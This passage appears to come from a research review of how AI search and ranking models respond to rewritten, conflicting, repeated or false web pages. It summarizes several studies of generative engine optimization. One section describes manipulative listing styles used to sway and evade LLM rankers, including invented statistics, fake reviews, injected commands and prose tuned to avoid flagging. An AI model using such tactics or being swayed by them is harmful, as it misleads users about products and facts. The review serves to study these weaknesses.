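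So GPT-4o-mini can devote much more of an answer to a rewritten page, even though simpler rewrites hardly changed the order in which it cited pages. These results are hard to compare because both the rewrites and the measures differed. One of the rules Wu and colleagues extracted was to cover the topic comprehensively, which gives the model more to cite, so their gain may come largely from added content. They report that answer quality held up, and most of their scores did, but one measure of faithfulness to the sources fell from 96.5 to 85.0 on research questions with Claude 3 Haiku.

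Word share is still in common use. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (September 2026) evaluates a new method with word share and its position-adjusted version. For factual questions, word share may be closer to adoption than citation order is, because a sentence that cites a page usually repeats something from it. For product recommendations, a listing's place in the ranking is closer to what the seller cares about. Neither word share nor citation order measures whether the answer endorses a page's claim, since a model could cite a page first and at length in order to disagree with it.

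### The effect of position in the context

Puerto and colleagues compared their rewrites with moving the unedited page to the top of the model's context. The table gives the average number of places gained in the citation order.

| Domain | Best rewrite, GPT-4o-mini | Moved to the top, GPT-4o-mini | Moved to the top, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail goods | 0.36 | 2.77 | 1.61 |
| Video games | 0.24 | 1.89 | 0.93 |
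| Books | 0.14 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| Web questions | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| News | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Debates | 0.32 | 1.54 | 0.56 |

The gain from the top position was significant in every domain on both models, but the advantage shrank quickly further down. On GPT-4o-mini, a retail listing gained 1.78 places when it was in the second position and 0.67 in the third, and lost 0.18 in the fifth. For web questions, even the third position was slightly harmful.

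From this, Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional search engine optimization has much more influence than rewriting. But the comparison overstates the advantage of search optimization, because the experiment measures the benefit of the top position to a page that already has it. Any site can rewrite its page, but only one can rank first, and no search campaign can guarantee that result. The benefit also depends on whether a product puts the highest-ranked page at the top of the model's context, which companies generally don't disclose.

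The effect of moving the page also complicates reading this as support for the retrieval view. The page was in context both before and after the move, so its chance of exposure, P(E), did not change. The move changed how the model treated the same text, which is an effect on P(M|E). A good search ranking may thus help a page both by getting it into the context and by getting it a better place there.

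### Newer models and better rewriters

Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, ran a similar experiment with stronger models. They collected requests for product advice from a Reddit forum about durable goods, had language models rephrase them as requests to a shopping assistant, and paired each with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 of these requests, they had a model rewrite one of the ten listings, chosen at random, without access to the request. Five models released in 2025 ranked the ten listings before and after the rewrite. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

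In the simplest version, the rewriting model got a one-sentence instruction to make a language model more likely to rank the product highly. Rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised a listing by 0.56 and 0.57 places on average across the five rankers. Rewrites by GPT-4o-mini lowered it by 0.36 places on average, and all five rankers placed it lower, though Llama did so only slightly. The standard error for each individual ranker's result is less than 0.1.

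This casts doubt on how far the findings of Puerto and colleagues generalize, because they used GPT-4o-mini for all their rewrites. Those rewrites may not have been good, so the models they tested may respond to good writing more than the results suggest.

The effect of a rewrite also depends on which model does the ranking. Pages rewritten by Claude rose 1.12 places when Llama ranked them and fell 0.20 when GPT-5 did. The average gain, about half a place out of ten, is small.

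Bagga and colleagues then tried fifteen style instructions, with GPT-4.1 as the rewriter. Most of them lowered the listings' rankings. An authoritative style lowered a listing by 1.40 places on GPT-5 and 0.07 on Llama. Advertising language lowered it by 1.17 to 2.29 places on all five rankers. Some of this drop probably occurred because the researchers had instructed the rankers to put listings with exaggerated guarantees near the bottom, while their instruction for the authoritative style included phrases such as "we guarantee."

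Next, they had a language model repeatedly revise each instruction based on the rankings it produced. This improved results for 63 of the 75 combinations of instruction and ranker. The fifteen instructions also became more alike. The revised versions called for labelled sections, the terms that buyers search for, typical uses and answers to likely questions, while still requiring that the facts be preserved.

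The instructions improved mostly because they had started out bad. When GPT-5, which Bagga and colleagues kept out of the revision process as a test, was the ranker, only four of the fifteen revised instructions produced an average gain, and the best gained 0.11 places with a standard error of 0.07. Averaged over all five rankers, the best revised instruction gained 0.29 places, about half the gain when GPT-5 rewrote pages using the single-sentence instruction. The choice of rewriter therefore mattered more than an elaborate prompt.

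The length of a rewrite and its use of bulleted lists together accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in rank changes. Bulleted lists helped a little. GPT-5, which shortened listings by about 14 words on average, did better than GPT-4.1, which lengthened them by about 170.

One example suggests that a rewrite can give the ranking model a direct match for a buyer's situation by making an obvious inference explicit. A listing for shoe insoles advertised comfort all day and all night. The rewrite described them as ideal for nurses, shop workers and anyone else who stands all day. The listing was paired with a request from someone buying footwear for hospital work, although the rewriting model had no information about this request. It is debatable whether the change counts as new wording or new content. Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites from one revised instruction with the originals and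 rated their faithfulness at 91.1 out of 100 on average. The lowest-scoring rewrites added ordinary marketing claims, such as calling a pair of flip-flops comfortable and stylish.

### The same edits across studies

Several edits recur in these experiments, so their effects can be compared across models and measures. Wu and colleagues reran the original nine rewrites on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Bagga and colleagues wrote their own instructions for the same styles and did not test added statistics or quotations as ordinary edits. In the table, the first two columns of results give the change in word share in percentage points, and the other three give places gained or lost.

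| Edit | Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Wu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Puerto and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, web | Puerto and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, retail | Bagga and colleagues, GPT-5, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | +8.3 | +3.6 | 0.00 | +0.06 | – |
| Statistics | +6.4 | +1.1 | −0.53 | −0.07 | – |
| Fluency | +5.6 | +4.6 | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.21 |
| Technical terms | +3.6 | +2.0 | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.36 |
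| Authoritative tone | +2.3 | +2.9 | −0.04 | +0.11 | −1.40 |
| Rare words | +1.2 | +0.2 | −0.07 | +0.09 | −0.62 |

The gains in word share also appeared with a second model from a different company, though adding quotations or statistics helped much less. No edit in the table reliably improves a page's place in the order. An author who wants a longer mention has some reason to try quotations or smoother prose, but little evidence supports adopting a particular tone to rise in AI recommendations.

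The fluency row bears most directly on the strong retrieval-only thesis, that wording has no effect after retrieval when the facts stay the same. The fluency rewrite changed a listing's place by an average of −0.21, −0.40, −0.33, −0.15 and +0.13 on the five rankers that Bagga and colleagues used. The standard errors are about 0.06, and the competing listings were identical before and after. If wording had no effect, all five averages should be close to zero. The thesis could still be true if GPT-4.1 dropped or added some facts while smoothing the prose, which is quite possible, since nobody checked these rewrites for faithfulness. Still, the simplest explanation is that phrasing has a real but small effect, whose direction varies between models and is hard to predict.

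### Do models notice manipulation?

Sellers could also rise in the ranking by deceiving the model. To test this, Bagga and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite 200 listings in fourteen manipulative styles. A few styles inserted commands to the model, which raises different issues from persuasion, but most used dishonest or exaggerated claims to win over a reader. In the ranking prompt, the researchers instructed each model to list any products with questionable descriptions and put them near the bottom.

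All five models flagged every listing with extreme superlatives as suspicious and moved these listings down by 2.3 to 4.2 places. The models differed on listings with invented statistics. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini flagged at least 97% of them and moved them down by 1.6 to 3.3 places. DeepSeek and Llama flagged about 60% of them but moved them up by about 1.7 places on average. Llama also flagged 76% of listings with made-up reviews yet raised them by 1.6 places, so evidently a model can be influenced by a description it has identified as suspicious.

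The style that worked on every ranker imitated the prose that language models are thought to favour, and Bagga and colleagues classify it as an attack. It raised listings by 0.41 to 1.01 places, and the models flagged 3% to 18% of them.

Bagga and colleagues also had a model revise four of the instructions, three of which had started as attacks, to rank well and avoid being flagged. The revised instructions drifted toward neutral, factual-sounding prose. On average, the flag rate fell by 60 percentage points and the listings rose 2.2 places, mostly by regaining what the cruder versions had lost. The researchers conclude that, with this defence in place, gains come from better content and not from manipulation.

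That conclusion is too strong. The ranking models saw only the listings, so they could recognize an implausible boast but could not check whether a kettle lasts ten years. A seller who states a false figure calmly might avoid being flagged. The experiment is good evidence that blatant hype is a poor strategy against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the developer has told them to watch for it. It is much weaker evidence about plausible lies, or about systems without such an instruction.

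### When every site edits its pages

Most of these experiments improve one page and leave its competitors unchanged. Puerto and colleagues also applied the same rewrite to more pages, from one up to ten. The average gain per page fell steadily as more pages used it, and was close to zero when all of them did.

The end point follows from the measure. If an answer cites the same ten pages, one page can only move up when another moves down, so the average change across all ten must be zero. A simple model shows what happens on the way there. Suppose a rewritten page overtakes each unedited page above it with probability p, and rewritten pages keep their order among themselves. If k of ten pages use the rewrite, then on average

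gain for each rewritten page = p × (10 − k) / 2

loss for each unedited page = p × k / 2

The retail gain of 0.36 places for a single rewritten page corresponds to p = 0.08. With five rewritten pages, each gains 0.20 places and each unedited page loses 0.20. With ten, no page gains. But a site that rewrites its page improves its position by 4.5p, or 0.36 places, however many rivals have already done so. Each site therefore has a reason to adopt the rewrite, even though once all ten have, they are back where they started and have paid for the work.

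Aggarwal and colleagues got less uniform results when they rewrote all five pages at once. Rewriting for fluency, which had raised a single page's share by 28%, now changed the shares by between −4.4% and +5.2%, depending on the page's rank in Google. Adding citations raised the fifth-ranked page's share by 115.1% and reduced the top page's by 30.3%. The researchers see this as an opportunity for small sites. These are relative changes, and they look large partly because low-ranked pages may start with small shares. If, hypothetically, the fifth page began with 10% of the answer and the first with 30%, both would end up with about 21%.

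### Putting retrieval back

All of these experiments guarantee the rewritten page a place in the context, which the open web does not. If a rewrite increases a page's effect in context by a fraction a, but reduces its chance of getting there by a fraction b, it pays off only when

(1 + a) × (1 − b) > 1

Rewritten pages lost 16% of their top-ten places in SAGEO Arena, the test bed that Martinez describes. To offset that loss, a rewrite would have to make a page at least 19% more effective once in the model's context, but the implied gain was only about 12%. If the same loss applied to the original experiment, the 28% gain from fluency would still outweigh it, but the 10% gain from an authoritative tone would not.

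The loss is not inevitable, because Bagga and colleagues arrived at instructions to include the terms that buyers search for, which could raise a listing's keyword score and help it reach the model. Their experiment could not detect this effect because the ranking models always received the same ten listings.

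## When retrieved pages disagree, which one does the model follow?

The rewriting experiments measured how prominently an answer cites a page, not whether the answer agrees with the page's claim. A more direct test puts pages with opposite answers into the context and records which answer the model gives. Since every page is in the context, a page's text can only affect P(M|E), the chance that the answer makes the page's claim given exposure.

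Retrieved web pages often contradict each other. *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* presents 1,814 real questions with about ten retrieved paragraphs each, and for 57.2% of the questions, those paragraphs contained explicit contradictions. The share may be lower for ordinary searches, because the researchers were building a test of conflicting evidence.

### Two passages with opposite answers

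Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran the founding study of this kind, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. Two language models labelled each page's stance, and the researchers kept the pages where the labels agreed. From each page they took the passage closest in meaning to the question, about 365 words long on average. They tested five models from 2023, which were Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant. The Llama 2 Chat version of their dataset, ConflictingQA, has 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

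In each trial, a model received one passage for "yes" and one for "no," with an instruction to use only the text provided. The researchers then computed each passage's win rate:

win rate = trials in which the model gives the passage's answer / all trials with that passage

For example, a passage paired with six opposing passages, once in each order, has 12 trials. If the model follows it in nine of them, its win rate is 75%.

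To find out what makes a passage win, Wan and colleagues had Claude Instant edit the "yes" passages and reran the trials. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a passage. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered the win rate. Edits that tied the passage more closely to the question raised the win rate substantially. One of these edits began the passage with "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself. Another added a sentence that made the passage's stance obvious.

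The poor results for references and tone may have the same flaw as those of Puerto and colleagues, because a weak model, Claude Instant, did the rewriting. It also did no research, so it presumably invented the references it added, and real ones might do better. The unedited passages provide a partial check. In those, reading difficulty and vocabulary size did not predict win rates for any model, while similarity in meaning to the question strongly predicted them for every model except GPT-4. GPT-4 was the most capable of the five, so the similarity result may not hold for newer models.

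### Is relevance a kind of persuasion?

A defender of the retrieval view could reply that search engines also rank by relevance, so the model is just ranking again inside its context, and this may be a good description. The added heading could help the model understand how an unclear passage bears on the question, or it could give the passage more weight against its rival. Wan and colleagues had already discarded any passage whose stance the model misread when there was no rival text, so the model could get the answer from each remaining passage without the heading. This suggests that the heading mostly affects how much weight the model gives a passage against its rival.

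The heading changes which answer the model gives, even though it adds no evidence about aspartame and both passages are in the context with or without it. Even if we call this effect ranking, it contradicts the strong retrieval-only thesis that wording cannot change P(M|E). It is persuasion in the sense that the model follows one of two sources, but not persuasion by argument, because the heading gives no reason to think the passage is right.

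The distinction hardly matters to an author. Stating the question and the answer plainly at the start of a passage may make the model more likely to follow it and may also raise its retrieval score.

### One argument in many versions

AI search systems usually retrieve more than two pages, and several may make the same argument. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a dataset for studying this, with 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents, about nine per question. The documents are split almost evenly between the two sides.

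In the main experiment, Naphade recorded a model's answer without any documents, then added up to ten documents that all opposed it. The documents were all different in one version and paraphrases of a single document in the other. The table gives the share of questions on which the model changed its answer. "Gemini-2.5-FL" is apparently Google's Flash-Lite model.

| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
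|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed more answers on all four models. With 200 questions, each rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the agreement between models is better evidence than the gap on any one model.

Paraphrases worked better than different documents only as they accumulated. With one or two documents in the context, different documents worked better. Models that changed their answer did so after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different documents, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases.

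Two features of the design may exaggerate the effect of repetition. A typical question in GroupQA has only four or five documents on each side, while a language model can produce any number of paraphrases, so the different documents may have run out first. The experiment also partly compares machine-written text with ordinary web pages, because an OpenAI model wrote the paraphrases.

Repetition had less effect when the context already contained one document on each side. All the models then needed more evidence to change their answers. Llama-3.1-70B responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, though some smaller models still sometimes responded more to paraphrases. A search on a contested question will often return both sides, so the two-sided experiment may be the better guide to AI search. The one-sided experiment is closer to a data void, where a single publisher might supply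 every page.

The order of the documents had a small effect. With one document on each side, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting that answer came first.

Naphade also reports that larger models adapted less to the documents. A curve fitted to ten Llama and Qwen models gives the average change in the probability of "yes" as

change = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097

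This works out at 0.18 for a model with one billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion, a modest decline, and size accounts for only about half of the variation between models. Naphade describes DeepSeek-R1-8B as about ten times more changeable than Llama-3.1-70B, but this comparison is doubtful because the numbers behind it nearly match the change in each model's average answer, where shifts toward "yes" and "no" cancel out. In the general test on all the questions, the two models changed their answers at much more similar rates, 17.1% and 12.1%.

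### Source labels and copies

The documents in both datasets had no web addresses or dates, so the models had little information about who published them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested source labels directly on 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used fictional people, places and products, so no model could have learned the facts in training. Each model received two tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's date of birth, and had to choose between the values.

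The researchers recorded the probability of each answer without source labels, then again after attributing the tables to invented sources. The difference measures the effect of the labels. If the labels raise an answer's probability from 50% to 62%, for instance, the effect is 12 percentage points.

The models generally favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. Every model also favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available," and tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

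Schuster and colleagues also added "Can't be answered" as a third option. This was a sensible answer, at least without labels, because nothing else distinguished the two tables. Most models rarely chose it, although Qwen2.5 32B gave it an average probability of 59.4% when there were no labels.

The next experiment separated the effect of the number of sources from the effect of the number of copies. One table attributed a fact to a government agency. The researchers presented a conflicting claim from social media in three ways and compared each with the ordinary case of one table per side.

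| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different accounts | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables, both from the same account | 30.0 |
| One table, attributed to both accounts | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, all 13 models switched from the government's version to the social media version. In the third case, they kept to the government's version. A second copy from the same account had about five times the effect of a second account, even though the copy adds no evidence and a second account may add some. The models had the information they needed to discount the copy, because the label showed that both tables came from one account.

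Telling models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore their original order of preference. Fine-tuning worked better, which shows that the bias is not inevitable in language models. After fine-tuning, and with a prompt about credibility, the effect of repetition on Gemma-3-4B fell from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government and social media sources disagreed.

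These models had to pick an answer immediately, and reasoning first might help. Naphade found that asking for step-by-step reasoning shifted the average probability by less than half a percentage point, but asked for it only after the model had answered, so this is a weak test of models that reason before they write.

### Counting pages and counting sources

An invented example shows why copies should count for less. Someone asks whether the battery in a certain hearing aid lasts 20 or 30 hours, and the search returns seven pages. Five say 30 hours, all repeating the manufacturer's press release. The other two say 20 hours, and each reports its own test. A count of pages favours 30 hours by five to two, but the five copies are really one source, so independent sources favour 20 hours by two to one.

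Suppose that the two answers are equally likely at the start, and that each source is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. By Bayes' rule, each source then multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. The odds that the battery lasts 30 hours are

counting pages: 2.33⁵ / 2.33² ≈ 12.7, a probability of 93%

counting sources: 2.33 / 2.33² ≈ 0.43, a probability of 30%

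Someone who treats the five copies as separate evidence will be very confident of an answer that is probably wrong.

Accuracy matters as well as independence, so a single source with an excellent track record can outweigh two mediocre ones. If the manufacturer's claims about batteries are right 90% of the time, its press release multiplies the odds of 30 hours by 9, while the two tests together divide them by 5.4. The probability of 30 hours is then 62%.

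Many pages do not cite a source for their figures, so neither a person nor a model can always tell how many independent sources a figure has. A careful reader would look for similar wording and the same errors across pages, which suggest a common source.

Repetition is also hard to classify as either exposure or persuasion. Getting five versions of a claim into the context is a matter of exposure, and a publisher could do it with five dull pages that each rank well. But the experiments show that the extra versions also change which answer the model gives. Someone who only tracks whether a particular page gets retrieved would miss this effect.

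### Dates and formatting

A page's publication date can also affect the outcome. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) tested seven language models as rerankers by adding artificial publication dates to passages without changing the text. All seven models moved passages with newer dates up the list. The average date in the upper half of the list became 0.3 to 1.3 years more recent, depending on the model and the test collection. In pairwise comparisons, adding dates reversed more than a quarter of Llama 3 8B's choices.

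Recency is a good reason to prefer a page about train times, but not one about the boiling point of water. A site can also change the date on a page without updating anything else. The experiment measured relevance judgements, so it shows that dates can influence which pages reach the answering model. It did not measure how much dates affect the answer when two pages in the context disagree.

*Quantifying the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which models answered inconsistently when the same document appeared in different formats, including Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. This evidence is harder for an author to use, because inconsistency alone does not show which format to choose.

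### Pages the model wrote itself

Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured machine-generated passages over other retrieved text. More recent experiments suggest that a model may favour its own answers in particular. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) gave models questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" along with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. They had each model expand one of its answers into an article, replaced one of the pages with that article, and asked the question again. Both authors work at Graphite, which has a tool for tracking AI answers.

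On 101 questions that compare named things, GPT-5.2 Chat cited the self-written articles at a rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for original pages that a detector classified as AI-generated and 7.4% for those it classified as human-written. The small difference between the last two rates suggests that GPT-5.2 Chat did not have a strong general preference for machine-written text.

Druck and Smith found citation rates of 38.2% for self-written articles and 13.3% for the others, even when they compared only pages with top scores for directness, organization and relevance. They limited the comparison this way because the self-written articles might have been better pages. Scores from GPT-5.2 indicated that those articles answered the question more directly and were better organized.

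This comparison does not show whether the model responds to its own style or conclusions. An article based on the model's answer will tend to agree with what the model would write anyway, so it is a natural page to cite. It also summarizes the other pages, which makes it another case of repetition without new evidence. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they cannot separate style from content and suggest testing an article that gives a different answer.

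Besides attracting citations, the articles also made the answers more alike. Before any replacement, all ten answers contained the same set of items for about 3% of the 101 questions. That share was 22.8% after the first replacement and 28.7% when self-written articles replaced every page. In the example about streamers, after five rounds of replacement, each streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. One who had appeared in half of the original answers was now in all of them, and another who had often appeared was in none. When the researchers repeated the simulation, different streamers remained, so the process can turn a chance variation in one answer into an apparent consensus.

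Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also cited their own articles disproportionately, and their answers became less varied. Druck and Smith do not claim that this is already happening on the web, where a model's articles compete with new pages from other writers. In their most realistic simulation, answers to most questions still became uniform, even though the articles had to compete with the original pages for retrieval.

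### Comparison with human readers

Wan and colleagues conclude that models undervalue features that people find important, such as references and a neutral tone. However, they compared their results with earlier studies of how people judge websites, rather than testing people on the same pairs of passages. Those studies typically asked people for their opinions, whereas Wan and colleagues inferred what sways a model from its answers. People, too, may follow sources they would not rate as the most credible.

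Models and people seem to respond more similarly to repetition. Schuster and colleagues point to research on the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it before. This effect can outweigh the credibility of the source. Models and people differ more in how they respond to a source's personal characteristics. People tend to believe those with academic titles more readily, and in some studies men, but titles had only a weak effect on the models, and most models slightly favoured women.

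Human judgement is therefore a poor standard for what a model should do. A careful reader would ask where each page got its information, how reliable that source has been, and how good the page's evidence is. The models' preference for institutions is a rough substitute for checking a source's track record, although an institution can be wrong and an individual can be the best witness. Their response to copies shows that they are poor at judging whether pages are independent of each other.

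It is less clear how well models judge the quality of evidence. Naphade had language models grade each document in GroupQA by whether it contained features such as citations, data or expert testimony, and they rated about three quarters as weak. Naphade considered these grades too subjective to use in the experiments, so the results do not show whether models follow one strong document over several weak ones.

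A model's report of which page convinced it is not a reliable guide to which page it followed. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing each passage was, the ratings had little to do with the win rates. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then tested this by removing each one in turn. The model named the right document for 26% of questions, while guessing among nine would give about 11%. Schuster and colleagues found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, the model followed the kind of source it rated as less credible. Removing pages one at a time and asking the question again is a safer way to find out which page an answer depends on.

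## When does a text override what the model already learned?

A retrieved page may also contradict what the model learned in training. Sometimes the page is right, because the world has changed since the developer collected the training data. Other times it is wrong, or somebody planted it, and the model should ignore it.

Experiments on this conflict mostly follow the same steps. Researchers ask a question without any documents and record the model's answer, which shows its prior. They then write a document that supports a different answer, put it in the context with the same question, and count how often the model switches. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) defines two useful rates:

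stubborn rate = P(model keeps its answer | the answer was right and the document is false)

persuasion rate = P(model gives the right answer | its own answer was wrong and the document is true)

A model that uses documents well scores high on both measures. A model that ignores every document has a perfect stubborn rate but never corrects its mistakes, so an experiment with only false documents cannot distinguish it from a model that rejects only false ones.

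### Clumsy and coherent documents

Early studies found that models kept to what they had learned when a document contradicted it. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traced much of this to how researchers made their false documents, by swapping one name for another in a true passage. In one example, the edited sentence calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C.

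Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write a new passage in support of each false answer. One passage named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, citing a government website and a royal palace. They tested eight models from 2023, partly on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works. When the context contained two such passages and none supporting the model's own answer, ChatGPT kept its answer only 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%, excluding replies of "uncertain." So the way a document presents a false claim can decide whether a model adopts it. But the new passages also contained invented evidence, so the effect is not due to wording alone.

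The models kept their own answers more often when one passage supported the answer and one opposed it. In that case GPT-4 kept its answer 65.4% of the time, and about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it may be reasonable. If two equally good documents contradict each other, together they give a reader no reason to change their mind. The supporting passage may also have had an advantage because the model wrote it from memory. Druck and Smith found that models disproportionately cite articles they wrote themselves.

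The effect of order is harder to justify. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second. The order made almost no difference to GPT-4's answers.

### Firm priors and implausible claims

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how much it matters how firmly a model holds its prior answer. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with an excerpt containing the answer, and then changed the answer in the excerpt by varying amounts. For example, they changed a maximum daily dose of 30 mg to values from 3 mg to 300 mg, and the name of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya to Sandra Gumulya or, at the extreme, Sandy Bubbleyumya.

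GPT-4o followed a wrong excerpt 60.8% of the time when its own answer was right, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus. When their own answer was wrong and the excerpt was correct, both models followed the excerpt about 90% of the time, so Opus followed fewer wrong excerpts but used correct ones about as often.

A model was less likely to adopt a false value the further that value was from the truth. GPT-4o, for example, accepted the name Sandra Gumulya but not Sandy Bubbleyumya. Adoption also fell as the model's confidence in its unaided answer rose, with confidence measured by the probability it had assigned to the words of that answer. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so a ten-percentage-point rise in confidence lowered adoption by 1 to 4.5 points.

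GPT-4o's adoption of false answers fell from 58.2% to 38.3% when the researchers added four other documents on similar subjects. AI search systems usually supply several pages, so tests with a single document may overstate how easily one false page can lead a model to a false answer.

The benchmark has some flaws. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and one published example gives the Olympic record for 10,000-metre speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require skating at more than 700 km/h.

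Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured memory strength in a different way, by checking whether a model gives the same answer to different phrasings of a question. They asked each question in seven paraphrases, put matching answers into groups, and calculated

S = Σ (N / 7) · ln(N / 7)

where N is the number of answers in a group and the sum runs over the groups. If all seven answers agree, S is 0, the highest possible score. If six agree and one differs, S is −0.41, and seven different answers give −1.95. For all six models tested, the stronger the memory, the more often the model kept its own answer against a false sentence.

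They also varied how they presented the false claim. The table gives, for three of the models, the percentage of questions on which each adopted it. The questions came from a set about relatively well-known subjects, and the models could also choose "uncertain."

| Evidence for the false answer | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct sentence | 48.0 | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| The same sentence twice | 77.5 | 83.7 | 75.2 |
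| The same sentence three times | 80.9 | 88.2 | 76.1 |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 87.3 | 93.1 | 83.3 |
| Three sentences with added details | 58.6 | 71.3 | 80.9 |
| The sentence and two sentences with added details | 69.7 | 83.9 | 85.5 |

The last two rows use slightly fewer questions, but the single sentence scored about the same on those questions as on the full set. For GPT-4 and Claude, restating the claim in different words worked best, and supporting detail helped much less. Exact repetition had little effect on ChatGPT or the Llama 2 models, so the older models were not simply easier to persuade. Given one false sentence, Claude 3.5 kept its own answer for only 2.0% of questions and chose "uncertain" for 41.6%.

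Popularity and consistency do not fully explain which facts a model keeps when a document contradicts them. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments on facts that change over time or attract dispute. Models were more likely to keep their learned answer on these facts, and this changeability predicted resistance to a document better than popularity did. This is surprising, because a model has good reason to defer to a page about something that changes often.

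### How far should a document move a reader?

Bayes' rule, used above to explain why copies should count for less, also gives a standard for how far a single document should move a reader. The reader should multiply the prior odds of a claim by how many times likelier the document would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If that factor is ten, a claim with a 5% prior goes from odds of 5 to 95 to odds of 50 to 95, or a probability of about 34%. A claim with a 50% prior rises to about 91%. The same page should therefore convince a reader who had no opinion, but a reader who was confident of another answer should still favour that answer.

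| Prior probability of the claim | After a document with a factor of 10 | After a document with a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 5% | 34% | 98% |
| 50% | 91% | 99.9% |

When there are two possible answers, a source that is right ten times out of eleven should multiply the odds of the answer it gives by ten. Few web pages are reliable enough to justify a factor of 1,000.

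Models roughly follow this rule, adopting a document's claim less often when their prior is firmer or the claim is less plausible. But their priors seem to count for too little. If a document multiplies the odds of its claim by ten, a reader who was 50% confident in the rival answer should end up 91% confident in the claim, while a reader who was 95% confident in the rival should end up at 34%. Over the same range, the steepest slope in *ClashEval* implies that adoption drops by only about 20 points. This comparison is loose, because an adoption rate is not a degree of confidence, and the probability a model assigns to its words may not match how often it is right. A model would also show a shallow slope if it placed enormous trust in every document.

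Repetition, on the other hand, has too much influence, as it did in the experiments by Schuster and colleagues. An exact copy adds no evidence, so it should not change the odds of an answer. But when Li, Zhou and colleagues repeated the false sentence once, GPT-4 went from slightly favouring its own answer (50.0% against 48.0%) to strongly favouring the false one (77.5% against 20.2%), which multiplied the odds of the false answer by about four. GPT-4 may have taken the repetition as a hint about which answer the questioner wanted, but that would still be a poor reason to believe a web page.

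### Have newer models become harder to persuade?

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five more recent models on 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. In the basic version, each question came after one false sentence, with no instruction about what to do with that sentence.

In another version, the model's own answer appeared earlier in the conversation, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. A third version, run on 100 of the questions, included a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction for the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows the percentage of false answers the model adopted. "Obscure" and "known" are the groups with the fewest and most page views.

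| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, known | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, known | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

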